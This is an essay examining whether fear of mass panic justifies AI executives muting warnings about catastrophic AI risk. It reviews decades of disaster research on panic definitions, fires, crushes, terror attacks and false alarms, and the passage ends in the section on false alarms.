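# Is Fear of Public Panic a Sound Reason for AI Executives to Stay Quiet? The Evidence from Disaster Research

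## What mass panic means and why it is raised against AI warnings

Some people who build artificial intelligence believe it could cause a catastrophe for humanity. AI executives have to decide how plainly to say so in public, and one reason people give for softening the message is that the public would panic. Since the 1950s, sociologists and psychologists have studied whether people panic in disasters, largely by visiting the scenes of fires, floods, storms and explosions and interviewing survivors. They report that mass panic is rare. Whether this finding applies to warnings about AI depends on what the researchers counted as panic, and on whether an executive who fears panic means the same thing.

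The argument is much older than AI. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) describes officials who hesitate to warn people because they expect the panic to do more damage than the disaster. The same concern extends to smaller events: according to an article in Scientific American, some emergency plans have marshals tell one another about a fire in code words so that nobody in the crowd overhears. The argument is that a warning frightens people, frightened people lose control of what they do, and their actions then do more harm than the warning prevents. Only the first of these claims is about a feeling. Distress is also a harm, but objecting to it is a different and more modest objection than predicting panic.

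### From the dictionary to panic flight

The sociologist Lee Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, starts from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines panic as fear beyond what the situation warrants, strong enough to drive people to "extravagant or injudicious" attempts to reach safety. Calling something panic in this sense means judging that the fear is too big for the danger and that the efforts to escape are foolish. Clarke notes that everyday use often adds selfishness, so that people in a panic will sacrifice others to save themselves. The US National Library of Medicine (2025), in its index of medical terms, defines panic as a state of intense anxiety and "unreasoning fear" that disorganises the personality. This medical definition requires neither a crowd nor an attempt to escape.

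Sociologists are divided in a similar way. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center now at the University of Delaware, studied panic for half a century. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) sorts most accounts into two groups. The older group defines panic as extreme and groundless fear, a meaning that goes back to the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly terrify people when nothing threatened them. The other defines it by behaviour, as flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon their young children to save themselves.

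Quarantelli's classic 1954 account of panic concerns flight. As *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) summarises it, the danger is so severe that people disregard their ordinary relationships and stop acting as members of any group. Quarantelli later called this behaviour nonsocial and non-rational, but added that it was not antisocial. The person running stops taking others into account but does not attack them. Her attention narrows to herself and the present moment, and she runs until she believes the danger is behind her.

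Aguirre, also a Delaware sociologist, objects that most studies of evacuations find that people in flight care a good deal about those around them. This doesn't refute the definition. If panic flight is nonsocial by definition, then evacuees who look after one another are not in panic flight, and Quarantelli, who thought the behaviour rare and short-lived, would have agreed. Aguirre also relays a stronger objection from the researchers Feinberg and Johnson. Writers on "mass panic" often leave unclear whether they mean a number of people who each panic or some property of the crowd as a whole, and then they describe the crowd with words that fit only individuals.

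### A checklist

The dictionary and the sociologists between them supply five things to look for:

1. Acute fear: the person believes that a serious danger is present or about to arrive.
2. Flight: the person runs, or struggles to get away.
3. Disregard of social ties: people stop helping, waiting for or making way for others, including those close to them.
4. Self-defeating conduct: what the person does makes her own situation worse, and she could have seen as much with the information she had.
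5. Many people at once: a large part of those exposed to the danger behave in this way at the same time.

A case that meets all five criteria is panic flight by a crowd. Mass panic is a wider category that requires every criterion except flight, since frightened people can do selfish and self-defeating things without running anywhere. The literature has no agreed figure for how many people make a "mass". Quarantelli observes that real cases usually involve a handful of people, and a handful in a hall of a thousand would not qualify as mass panic.

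This definition omits some familiar elements, including contagion. Many definitions include it, such as one by the researcher Keating, quoted in Bayat's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*. But contagion concerns how panic spreads, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a given act is panic. The claim that panic is contagious is also doubtful, because Quarantelli reports that even in extreme cases of panic flight, very few onlookers get caught up in it.

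The list leaves out irrationality because outsiders are poor judges of it. Bayat, who works for the Tehran Fire Department, notes that observers tend to label an act by its result. They call it panic if a man goes back into a burning building and dies, but heroism if he comes out with a child, though he may have known and intended the same things both times. The fourth item on the list therefore refers to what the person could have seen at the time.

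### What looks like panic and isn't

Fear is the state most often mistaken for panic. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, writes that any sane person will be scared in the face of great personal danger. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that scared people flee wildly, run about aimlessly or break down. Anxiety is even less like panic, because it concerns a danger that may come and can last for months without leading to drastic action. Someone who reads that AI might end human life and sleeps badly for weeks is anxious rather than panicked.

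Fast escape can look like panic on film even when it is sensible. Auf der Heide reports that 92% of the families who fled a fast-rising flood in Denver in 1965 left together. Freezing is roughly the opposite of flight, and Quarantelli treats the belief that disaster victims are too stunned to act as a separate myth.

Researchers disagree about whether a run on a bank or a supermarket counts as panic. The sociologist Neil Smelser, in a 1963 definition that Quarantelli quotes, called panic "collective flight based on a hysterical belief", and he meant it to cover investors selling shares as well as people escaping a threat. Aguirre also classes crowds outside banks as panic flight, while Quarantelli leaves financial panics to the economists. The reason to treat runs separately is that they can do real damage without false beliefs or loss of control. When supply is limited and people can guess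 fairly well what their neighbours will do, each person gains by moving before the others. Still, officials who talk of panic often mean a run. Clarke recalls that before the year 2000, when people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried that the public would rush to withdraw its money from the banks.

Moral panic has little in common with mass panic except the word. In the sociological sense, which Aguirre takes from Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, part of the population regards a category of people as dangerous, demands protection from them and presses the state for punitive measures, often on unfounded claims. Activists and organisations frequently stir up the alarm, and some gain politically from it. Clarke gives scares about witches, drugs and sex as examples. A moral panic can last for years and operates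 through parties, churches and newspapers. Its participants choose means that suit their ends, however much harm they do.

Aguirre sorts these uses of the word into five types: panic attacks in individuals; mass hysteria, in which physical symptoms without a medical cause spread through a school or factory; panic flight; moral panic; and a diffuse dread across a society that no longer trusts the people who manage its risks, as in the European alarm over mad cow disease. By his own guess, panic attacks and mass hysteria account for 75 to 80 per cent of the research literature on panic, moral panic for 15 to 20 per cent and panic flight for 5 per cent or less. The finding that people rarely panic in disasters concerns panic flight, which has the smallest of these shares.

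The categories of panic also overlap. Aguirre lists the mad cow alarm under both panic flight and society-wide dread, although it is hard to see how the public response to a cattle disease involved flight. An executive who predicts that the public would panic could mean a rush for the exits, a moral panic or a general dread, and studies of fires and floods bear directly only on the first.

### Four cases

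The checklist earns its keep on cases where people reach for the word and disagree about whether it fits.

| Case | Acute fear | Flight | Ties set aside | Self-defeating | Many at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd runs from a real fire | Yes | Yes | Only if people abandon or trample others | Usually not | Yes |
| A survivor says "it was panic" but helped others | Yes | Yes | No | No | One account cannot settle it |
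| A shopper buys extra food | Perhaps | No | Hardly | No | Only if others do the same |
| People campaign against a new technology | Seldom | No | No | Not on its face | Yes |

Footage of a running crowd looks convincingly like panic because it shows the three features of panic that a camera can pick up. Aguirre and a Mexican colleague reviewed hundreds of videos of the September 2017 Mexico City earthquake. In a preliminary analysis, they saw people running from buildings that they had good reason to think would fall. They saw no violence, and only three or four of the hundreds of people on film were screaming and crying uncontrollably. A crowd running from a fire becomes a panic when people push past their own companions and jam the exit.

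Survivors' use of the word "panic" misleads journalists and, sometimes, researchers. Clarke describes a passenger on American Airlines Flight 1420, which overran the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999 and burst into flames. The man told investigators that "panic set in", but he was describing how it felt. He then explained that he had found a hole in the fuselage, that he and several other men had tried to pull it wider, and that he had let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out ahead of him. After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, a fire official spoke of "absolute unrestrained panic", but in the passage that Auf der Heide quotes, the official went on to describe the difficulty of keeping people from going in.

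Cocking, a crowd psychologist at the University of Brighton, and his colleague John Drury studied how survivors of the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in England talked about it. Survivors had good reason to avoid the word "panic", because the authorities had at first falsely blamed the fans, but they still used it. One said that "blind panic" was the only way he could describe what had happened. According to the University of Sussex's summary of the research, survivors also described orderly behaviour and cooperation while people were in danger of death, and some used "panic" to blame the police.

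So a witness's use of the word "panic" is poor evidence that people panicked, and it is more sensible to ask what people did. The answers still need some caution, because a person who had shoved someone aside might well leave it out. Survivors of a nightclub fire that Aguirre studied said that they had not panicked but that the people around them had.

A shopper who buys a few extra tins ends up better off, and that alone rules out panic under the checklist. If enough people did the same, newspapers would call it panic buying. The harm comes from the number of shoppers and the limit on what the shop can restock, and each shopper may be acting quite reasonably. None of them would be panicking by the checklist's criteria, though a shop manager or a minister might find that irrelevant.

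The campaign meets almost none of these criteria. Campaigners plan, hold meetings and recruit their friends, which is close to the opposite of setting social ties aside. Critics may still call it a moral panic, but they would have to show that the alarm is out of proportion to the threat, which requires independent knowledge of the threat. People disagree about the size of the threat from AI, so anyone who uses the label has already taken a side. Aguirre, for example, describes fears about the harm from climate change as a type of moral panic, a description that many climate scientists would reject.

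### When panic flight becomes possible

Researchers have also tried to say when people do run blindly. Auf der Heide, drawing on earlier disaster studies, lists four conditions that usually have to coincide:

- People perceive an immediate threat of entrapment in a confined space.
- The escape routes seem to be closing fast.
- Flight looks like the only way to survive.
- Nobody is at hand to help.

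Together these describe someone who still has a chance to escape but is about to lose it. Panic requires some hope of escape. Quarantelli writes that people in a sunken submarine or a collapsed coal mine do not panic, because they see no way out. The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, whose textbook account Aguirre summarises, add that people compete hardest when exits are few and when they have little information about the threat.

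Mawson (2005), in *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster*, calls this the "entrapment theory" and treats company as the main factor instead. He argues that people under threat mostly move towards people and places they know, and that familiar companions calm them, which makes flight less likely. His account does agree with Auf der Heide's list that being alone matters.

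These conditions are more useful for ruling out panic flight than for predicting it. In 2003 a fire filled the Station nightclub in Rhode Island with thick, toxic smoke in under a minute, and crowds built up at the few ways out. Of the 465 people inside, 100 died. The fire matched the conditions very closely, but Aguirre, who led a study of the evacuation, found no consistent sign of irrational flight. The state's chief medical officer told him that the bodies did not have the marks that blows in a struggle would have left.

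A general warning about AI meets none of the four conditions. A chief executive who says that AI might cause a catastrophe in the coming years identifies no place that people must escape, no exit that is closing and no safe place to run to. A warning that an attack was under way in a particular city would come closer to meeting the conditions. But panic flight in response to a general warning is close to impossible, and no survey or experiment is needed to establish that.

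### Why the definition decides so much

Some researchers want to stop using the word "panic." Cocking quotes the sociologist Clark McPhail, who wrote in 1991 that the concept "should be expunged" from the language of social science. Cocking agrees, because planners who expect panic may turn to coercive crowd control and so create the danger they meant to avoid. Quarantelli came to a similar view late in his career. In a letter to Clarke, he called panic a label from popular speech and wrote that he would be hard pressed to cite more than a very few marginal instances of it in nearly 700 field studies. Aguirre would rather keep the term and compare kinds of panic, because they can feed one another, as moral panic and mass hysteria did in the Salem witch trials. Aguirre has a point, since officials will go on justifying silence by fear of panic even if sociologists drop the term, and someone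 has to be able to say what those officials are claiming.

Some engineers who model crowds have gone in the other direction. In *The Utility of a Panic Model on Simulating Crowd Disasters*, Ma, Wang and Larrañaga (2011) use what they call a weak definition of panic, "disorganization due to fear", and on that basis find panic everywhere in major crowd disasters and give it a vital part in the deaths. Bayat relays their view that nobody can measure panic directly and that observers have to infer it afterwards. Bayat suggests inferring it from signs such as the force of the crush, how many shoes people lost, and how many died through the fault of others. But if the deaths are the evidence for panic, it is circular to explain them by panic.

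Quarantelli and Ma and colleagues could agree about what happened in a disaster and still disagree about whether it was panic, because one definition is stricter than the other. Clarke's account of the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people, shows how strict a definition can be. As smoke and flames entered the room, some people pushed, screamed and jumped over tables. Clarke does not count this as panic, and remarks that nobody picked up a chair to hit the people in front. His view is reasonable, since most of the crowd had queued calmly and the building had too few exits. But many readers would call jumping over tables to get out "panic", and that is also a correct use of the word.

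With the bar that high, the claim that panic is rare is easy to defend but less informative than people think. An executive who knows that fleeing crowds almost never trample the weak still knows little about whether a frightening speech would lead people to empty the shops, withdraw their savings or threaten a laboratory's staff. Ma and colleagues set the bar too low, because nearly every alarming event causes some disorganisation. A warning that would cause panic in their sense might not do enough harm to justify keeping quiet.

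The prediction that the public would panic therefore needs testing in two senses. In the narrow sense, panic means that people flee blindly and forget one another, and evidence from fires, bombings and storms can show whether they do. In the everyday sense, the question is whether a warning leads many people, out of acute fear, to do things that harm themselves or others, whether or not they run. Hoarding that keeps shelves bare while a neighbour goes hungry would count, as would a bank failure caused by customers believing a rumour, but keeping extra tins in a cupboard would not.

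## What people do in fires, attacks and other disasters

Researchers first tested the narrow prediction that people in danger flee blindly and forget one another, and the US Army paid for much of the early work. In 1948 a layer of warm air trapped fumes from metalworks over Donora, Pennsylvania. Twenty people died and 7,000 fell ill. According to Atomic Skies' *Learning from the Storm* (2014), a history of the research that followed, the Army's chemical command noticed symptoms in many people who had never breathed the smog, and asked the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago to investigate. NORC's leaders thought they would arrive too late to collect good data, so they proposed a standing team that would travel to each new disaster and interview the survivors. The Army put up $50,000. Its planners feared that an atomic war would bring clogged evacuation routes and looting, and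 a tornado was about the closest thing to an atomic attack that they could study.

Charles Fritz, who led the team in the field, had some reason to doubt the planners. He had worked on the Strategic Bombing Survey, the US government's study of what Allied air raids did to Germany and Japan. Its researchers found that morale tended to rise under heavy bombing, but the officers who wrote the conclusions left that out. The survey also found that panic and flight were rare among German civilians, according to Aguirre. Clarke mentions some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm as the exception.

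Between July 1951 and August 1952, Fritz's team interviewed almost 1,000 people after plane crashes, gas explosions, an earthquake and a mine disaster, among other events. The largest study followed the tornadoes that killed 46 people in White County, Arkansas, in March 1952. Twenty-six researchers arrived thirteen days later, chose a representative cross-section of homes and interviewed 423 people for about an hour and a half each. Few later studies have had as good a sample. Most people were afraid, and most tried to do something about the danger, alone or with others. In the town of Judsonia, a quarter of the population, including more than half of the surviving men, began digging people out and tending the wounded hours before outside help came. The team found two cases of looting for gain, one of a cash register and one of a grand piano. Fritz and his colleague Eli Marks published a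 summary of the NORC work in 1954.

The encyclopedia article *Disaster Research* describes similar work at the time by sociologists at Oklahoma, Michigan State and Texas. Quarantelli, a former NORC researcher, founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963 with two colleagues and money from the federal civil defence office. He came to think that the sponsors had mostly wanted to be seen to be doing something, and that few of them took notice of the results. This strengthens the evidence, since nobody was paying for a reassuring answer and the first sponsor had expected the opposite.

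According to Atomic Skies, the new centre's founders also shifted their focus from how individuals react to how fire departments, police and other emergency organisations cope, and its students often worked by attaching themselves to the command staff during a disaster. So the nearly 700 field studies that Quarantelli mentioned to Clarke had trained observers around who would probably have heard about a panic if there had been one, but the studies did not count how many people panicked. Only the case studies provide counts or anything close to them.

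### A nightclub fire and two crushes

The sociologist Norris Johnson tested panic theory on single events, including the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club. The older theory predicted that people would push, shout and climb over others once the exits began to close. Johnson and his colleague William Feinberg studied how 1,215 patrons tried to leave the club's Cabaret Room, where 164 of them died. According to Aguirre's summary of their work, the predicted behaviour appeared briefly, when locked doors sent some people back against the flow. Most of the crowd stayed orderly even then, and people helped one another more often than they fought for position.

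Clarke writes that few people acted on their fear, though nobody counted how many pushed. All the deaths happened near the two exits that led outdoors. Clarke thinks more people would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner.

Feinberg and Johnson also found that people who had come in larger groups were more likely to die, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Aguirre's study of the Station nightclub fire found almost the same relationship, at 0.86. When that fire started, many of the women were standing in front of the stage while the men in their groups were at the bar. They headed towards each other through the smoke and reached the exits after everybody else. Patrons who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and died least often. People in a panic would have gone straight out as the lone patrons did, or behaved worse. This is stronger evidence than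 any interview against the view that people act selfishly in disasters, because it doesn't depend on how survivors described their own conduct.

Johnson also studied the deaths of eleven people outside the Riverfront Coliseum in Cincinnati in December 1979, as they waited to see the rock group The Who. Time's *The Stampede to Tragedy* reported that the first people arrived at about one in the afternoon and that some 8,000 had gathered by early evening. Most held general admission tickets. Johnson's *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (1987) used transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and police on duty, and concluded that panic had not caused the deaths. In Clarke's account, about 25 people fell after the doors opened. Those around them formed a human cordon to protect them, but the people further back could not see what had happened and kept pushing forward.

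The crush at Cincinnati shows that the word "panic" can be misapplied, though it is often cited as proof that people don't panic. The people pushing did not know of any danger, so the case is evidence of how frightened people behave only for those near the front who tried to save the fallen.

People were afraid in the crush at Bethnal Green underground station in east London, which served as an air-raid shelter during the Second World War. On 3 March 1943 a siren sent people running to the station, and about 1,500 got inside within ten minutes. A woman holding a child fell near the bottom of a dark, uneven stairway with no central handrail, others fell over her, and 173 people died. The official inquiry put most of the blame on the crowd, concluding that people had mistaken British anti-aircraft rockets for German bombs and lost control of themselves. In *Beyond ‘stampedes’*, Barr, Drury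 and colleagues (2023) re-examined all 85 declassified transcripts from that inquiry, which contain the evidence of 79 witnesses.

Only two witnesses said they had mistaken the rockets for bombs. Most of those with the best view of the first fall did not connect it with any surge. Wardens were missing from their posts at the entrance, and people at the top of the stairs thought they were seeing the usual queue, or that the staff had shut the door on them as they had before. So they kept pressing forward, even after the stairway had become deadly. Most had come in family groups, with the children protected in the middle.

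Twelve wardens, police officers and other officials used the word "panic", compared with six of the people seeking shelter, and each group mostly used it to describe the other. Barr and colleagues attribute the disaster to the density of the crowd, the lack of information about the blockage, and people's habit of entering the way they always had. A single researcher did the coding, and the team had set out to test the criticisms of panic theory, so an independent check might be useful. They concede that fear may have led a minority to follow routine without thinking. Their point about timing is harder to dismiss, because several police officers had told the inquiry that the trouble began about five minutes before the rockets fired.

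### Three attacks

Evacuees from the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 shared the stairs with thousands of others and had little idea of what was happening. Aguirre reports a detailed analysis by the researcher Connell of survivors' first-person accounts in newspapers, which described people following rules that nobody had announced. They went down in single file, kept quiet, did not cut in, and passed information and supplies along the line. Some survivors reported people being trampled, though Clarke calls such reports unusual. Almost everyone below the floors that the planes hit got out alive, and survival depended mainly on which floor a person was on.

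The boat evacuation of Manhattan on 11 September 2001 gets less attention than the evacuation of the towers, but it is in some ways a better test of whether people panic. Hundreds of thousands of people wanted to leave, and places on the ferries and tugboats were limited. Researchers who studied the evacuation found that people did not compete with one another to escape. The Coast Guard relaxed its passenger limits, and the boat crews organised the rest among themselves.

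Most of the people caught up in the July 2005 bombings of London's transport system were strangers on their way to work. John Drury and his collaborators studied accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. The accounts describe a feeling of unity that came from the shared experience, and people who took risks to help strangers while believing they were still in danger. This is nearly the opposite of panic, which is defined by disregard for others. However, many of the accounts first appeared in the media, and journalists do not choose their interviewees at random.

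On 13 November 2015, three gunmen attacked a concert attended by around 1,500 people at the Bataclan in Paris and killed 90 of them. For *Nature and determinants of social actions during a mass shooting*, Dezecache, Martin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 survivors and counted 426 episodes in which one person did something to or for another. They classed 290 of these, about two-thirds, as supportive, such as holding a stranger's hand, making a tourniquet from clothes, or calling out that a gunman was reloading. In one dressing room, people voted on whether to open the door and who should speak to the police.

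They classed 121 episodes as unsupportive. In 69 of these, people used physical force at others' expense, on purpose or not, mostly by pushing or trampling to reach the exits. Twenty-eight of the 32 survivors reported at least one such act. Other episodes involved neglect or orders given without regard for the person receiving them. One survivor described letting go of their husband's hand, stepping over bodies and not looking back. A man with a ten-year-old child threatened to kill the people behind a locked door unless they opened it.

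Nobody counted these acts as panic, and by a strict definition most of them weren't. Pushing towards an exit while a man is shooting into the crowd may well improve a person's chances of survival. But if seven in eight people had told an interviewer about trampling, shoving and the like, a newspaper would have called it a panic, with some justification. An account that describes people in disasters only as civil leaves out episodes like these 69.

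The Bataclan study is also the only one of these that tried to measure when people help. Among actions the survivors took themselves, the odds that an action was supportive were about two thirds lower when escape was possible. Across all the episodes, people were also somewhat less likely to help while under direct fire, though that effect was small relative to its margin of error. Some people ran when they could, and the voting and hand-holding took place among those who were trapped.

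### Why people look after one another

In Johnson's explanation, people arrive at a nightclub with roles, as husbands, waiters, hosts and strangers in a queue. A fire puts them in danger but gives them no signal that those roles no longer apply. So waiters direct their customers to the exits and families leave together. Feinberg and Johnson found that relations of role and status lasted throughout the escape at the Supper Club. Popular summaries tend to leave out Johnson's further argument, in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (1987), that people do become aggressive and selfish when they come to believe that the situation no longer requires civility and that competition is legitimate. He calls this "unregulated competition" and denies that it is irrational.

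That last step means that ugly scenes do happen, although the theory calls them something else. It also usefully suggests that people start shoving when they conclude that everyone else already is. The theory doesn't fully explain heroism, however. Dezecache and colleagues point out that no ordinary rule of politeness requires anyone to risk death for a stranger, yet people in disasters repeatedly do.

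Mawson draws on research into attachment in young animals and children to argue that people under threat seek familiar company. In his account, a threat alarms people when it doesn't fit their mental map of the people and places they know, and they head for what is familiar even if that means going towards the danger. What they do therefore depends on how much danger they perceive and where the people they are attached to are. They are most likely to run when the danger seems great and those people are elsewhere, and they will usually be running to them.

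Several kinds of evidence suggest that people in danger seek out those they are attached to. Jonathan Sime, who studied the 1973 Summerland fire, found that ties to other people strongly influenced which exit someone chose. Children in wartime London showed few signs of distress in air raids, even violent ones, if a parent was with them, and did much worse when separated from their parents. In community disasters, the people who leave tend to be visitors. The deaths in large groups at the Supper Club and Station fires also fit, since people who look for their companions in a burning building use up the time they have to get out. Attachment explains helping less well, because wanting to be near someone is different from assisting them, and a person who clings to a friend in a doorway may block it. It also doesn't explain why someone would shout directions to a crowd of strangers.

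Drury's explanation is meant to explain how strangers behave. Passengers in an underground carriage have nothing in common except the carriage until a bomb puts them all in the same danger. Each then begins to think in terms of "us" rather than "me", and the concern people usually reserve for friends and family extends to everyone in the carriage. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a paper from this school, goes further, claiming that norms and existing relationships can also mostly be understood as forms of shared identity.

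The Bataclan interviews offer some evidence for this, since survivors who felt closer to the crowd reported doing more to support others. Dezecache and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, and that people may have felt close because somebody had helped them. People in the same disaster also don't always share the same fate. Another team, studying the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, found competitive behaviour near the lifeboats, where some people were about to be saved and others were not.

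These explanations compete less than Johnson, Mawson and Drury suggest. Johnson's accounts well for the waiters, Mawson's for the couples who crossed a smoke-filled room to find each other, and Drury's for strangers who take risks for one another. None was designed for people who hear bad news at home, but their implications for that case are fairly clear. Someone watching a frightening interview on television has her family within reach, and all the ordinary rules still apply. The shared fate would be missing, at least until most viewers agreed that the danger was real.

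### What the interviews can miss

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what survivors said afterwards. NORC reached Arkansas in thirteen days, and the Bethnal Green inquiry took its evidence within a fortnight, but the Bataclan survivors spoke seven to twelve months after the attack. By then people have told their stories many times, and their accounts may have become fixed. Dezecache and colleagues argue that poor memory should affect helpful and selfish acts about equally, so comparisons between situations should hold. That seems right for their comparison of people who could escape with people who could not, but it doesn't make the total number of selfish acts reliable. They also say their method cannot show whether supportive acts were more common than unsupportive ones.

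Survivors' accounts also leave out the experiences of those who died, roughly one in seven of the people in the Cabaret Room and more than one in five at the Station. If other people knocked some of them down, those responsible may have survived and have every reason not to mention it. This objection is serious, but the group-size finding points in the other direction. The dead were disproportionately people who had come with others and probably stayed to look for them, so their missing accounts might contain more devotion than the survivors' do. The bodies at the Station also lacked the marks that a struggle would have left.

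Survivors' reluctance to admit selfish acts is easier to document. Station survivors said that others had panicked but they had not, and at Bethnal Green officials and shelterers blamed each other. Researchers usually try to correct for this by asking people what they saw as well as what they did. This helps only in part, because survivors may also want to protect the reputation of the crowd they were in. It worked to some extent in the Bataclan study, where all but one of the 32 survivors described unsupportive behaviour by someone.

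Selection could also bias the record if researchers preferred disasters in which people behaved well. Early on, though, they seem to have looked for panic. *The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community* (1958) came about because Harry Williams, who ran a federal advisory committee's disaster studies with Fritz, read a newspaper report of "panic" in the town of Port Jervis. The type of event studied is a bigger problem. The Disaster Research Center mostly studied what Quarantelli calls community disasters, in which a flood or an explosion disrupts a whole town. He writes that the conditions for panic are seldom present in these disasters and are more likely in a nightclub or hotel fire, so even a large sample of floods is weak evidence of how people behave in such fires.

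The record is also mostly Western. According to Quarantelli's *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (1988), the field's researchers came from the United States, Canada, some Western European countries and Japan. Five years later he could cite studies in about three dozen countries, but the theory still came from a few. Several of the worst crowd disasters have happened elsewhere. Around 130 people died at a football ground in Ghana in 2001 in what the press called a stampede, and Clarke notes that the police had fired tear gas into a crowd of 30,000 and that the exits were locked. Recent interviews with survivors of mass shootings in Thailand, reported in *Fear and Challenging Behaviour*, are much like those from Paris. One survivor hid in a women's restroom with about 20 people, who feared that a crying child would lead the gunman to them. Hiding together both increased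 their fear and comforted them. This is encouraging for the general theory, but a handful of interviews can't show how common such behaviour is.

Defenders of the rarity finding can reasonably answer the complaint about testimony by pointing to other evidence that agrees with it, including videos of the 2017 Mexico City earthquake and experiments. Haghani and Sarvi, whose work Aguirre reviews, ran controlled evacuations and found that people tended to avoid the exits that most others were using, and that raising the urgency did not change this. Simulations that assume frightened people copy the crowd had predicted the opposite. These experiments were well controlled, but the volunteers knew their lives were not at risk, so the experiments could not reproduce the fear of a real disaster.

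The study that relied least on memory found the most panic. On 17 July 1974 a bomb exploded in a room at the Tower of London while a researcher, D. D. Smith, was inside. Eighty people were there, most of them in families or groups of friends. Smith watched what they did and later interviewed survivors. By his count, 20 of the 80 panicked, another 20 acted confused, and panic appeared in six of the 21 groups. It also spread from one group to another, which is hard to reconcile with Quarantelli's view that panic doesn't spread. Members of some groups told one another when to stop rushing for the exit, so Smith concluded that norms still guided people even in this case.

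A quarter of the room is not "rare". This was one small event, and Smith may have used the word "panic" more loosely than Quarantelli would have. But trained observers are almost never present when a bomb goes off, and Smith was, so defenders of the consensus should have taken more interest in his account. Mawson cites another finding that fits the consensus poorly. In 1951 the psychiatrist James Tyhurst found that only 12 to 25 per cent of adults fled when told that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was about to arrive. Mawson uses this against the idea that danger makes people run, but he adds that three quarters or more engaged in "aimless and irrelevant movements". Quarantelli says flatly that disaster victims do not run around aimlessly, so the two claims can't both be entirely right.

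Aguirre's own review, published in November 2025, is the most recent. He upholds the consensus that the vast majority of evacuees behave rationally and with concern for others. He regards panic flight as partly governed by norms, and he considers the classic model, which others reject, partly supported. He also reports that Haghani and colleagues, comparing the social and physical sciences in 2019, found no agreement on what "panic" or "irrational" means.

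### Rare out of how many?

Clarke, who has done much to popularise the finding that panic is rare, concedes that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical evidence for it. He relies instead on the experience of people like Quarantelli. So a claim that panic is rare should state its denominator, but writers on the subject use several and don't always say which.

| Rare among | What the evidence offers | What limits it |
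|---|---|---|
| Disasters that researchers have visited | Quarantelli recalled very few marginal cases in nearly 700 field studies | Most were community disasters, and many studies concerned organisations |
| People present at one emergency | 20 of 80 at the Tower of London; a few of 1,215 at the Supper Club; no consistent sign at the Station | Each researcher counted something slightly different |
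| Emergencies in which people feel trapped | No count exists | Nobody has a list of such events to sample from |
| Causes of death | Johnson and Barr and colleagues both trace the deaths to something other than panic | They reconstructed the events from witness accounts |

The gap in the evidence on trapped crowds matters most to safety engineers. Suppose researchers had studied a random sample of a dozen fires in which all the conditions for panic flight were present, and had found no panic flight. That result would still be compatible with panic in as many as one such fire in five. Zero cases out of 700 would lower that upper limit to less than half of one per cent. People who say that panic almost never happens have something like the second figure in mind, but the evidence about burning nightclubs is closer to the dozen-fire example.

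Quarantelli's advice was narrower than the slogan others made of it. He told planners that panic was of very little operational importance in the great majority of community disasters and that they could ignore it when planning for one. He allowed for exceptions such as nightclub and hotel fires. Seventy years of fieldwork, with very few counterexamples, support his claim about community disasters, but the evidence about the exceptions is thin. A chief executive who warns the country about AI is not speaking to people in a smoke-filled room, so the better-supported claim applies.

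## When frightened people do over-react: false alarms, hoarding, runs and unordered evacuation

Critics of the finding that panic is rare can point to events other than fires and bombings. Crowds have run from attacks that were not happening, well over 100,000 people have left home when a governor had advised a few thousand to go, and shoppers have emptied shelves that suppliers could easily refill. These events are closer than a nightclub fire to what executives fear an AI warning would cause, because most of the people involved were in little danger when they acted and had learned of the threat from other people or the news.

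### Running from attacks that were not happening

On Black Friday, 24 November 2017, two men had an altercation on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus underground station in London. Some people thought they heard gunshots, and police received about 600 reports of gunfire. Armed officers arrived less than a minute after the first calls. Passengers streamed out of the station's eight exits, people in the street saw them running and ran too, and the flight spread in waves to places up to 0.8 miles away. Shops locked their doors with customers hiding in the basements. Police found no attacker and stood down after about an hour and a half. Sixteen people needed medical attention, one of them at a major trauma centre for leg injuries.

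To find out how often this happens, Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022), in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, searched a decade of British newspapers. They found 126 false alarms and could confirm that groups of people ran in 26 of them. The triggers included a menu board that fell over, an overheating laptop and an exploding e-cigarette. At a Liverpool coach station in 2014, people fled from an African woman who had collapsed, thinking she had Ebola. Running injured 19 people over the ten years, including the 16 at Oxford Street. The events that set off the alarms, among them a car crash and a release of unknown gas, injured 47.

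Nineteen injuries in ten years is a small number, but newspapers prefer dramatic events and may have left out minor injuries. Britain may also have been lucky. In Turin in June 2017, a crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots and fled. Three people died and more than a thousand were injured. Barr and his co-authors suggest that the British incidents were mostly smaller and involved less sustained running, whereas the Turin crowd was in a fairly enclosed square.

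The researchers describe pushing and trampling as relatively rare because they found them in fewer than half of the 26 incidents, which is a loose use of "rare". But the figure overstates how many people behaved that way, because they counted an incident if any report mentioned such conduct. Written reports also mentioned it more often than the videos showed it.

Barr, Drury and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a collective false alarm*, interviewed 39 people who had been around Oxford Street that day. Twenty said they ran and 14 said they hid. Six mentioned pushing, especially at doorways. Some people helped strangers who had fallen, and shop staff took people in although they feared that one of them might be an attacker. But help was sporadic, and the researchers concede that it fell short of what survivors of real attacks describe. They attribute this to the vagueness of the threat. Nobody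 knew where the supposed gunman was, any stranger might be him, and people in different streets had different experiences. People felt a sense of unity mainly in the shop basements, where they waited in small groups.

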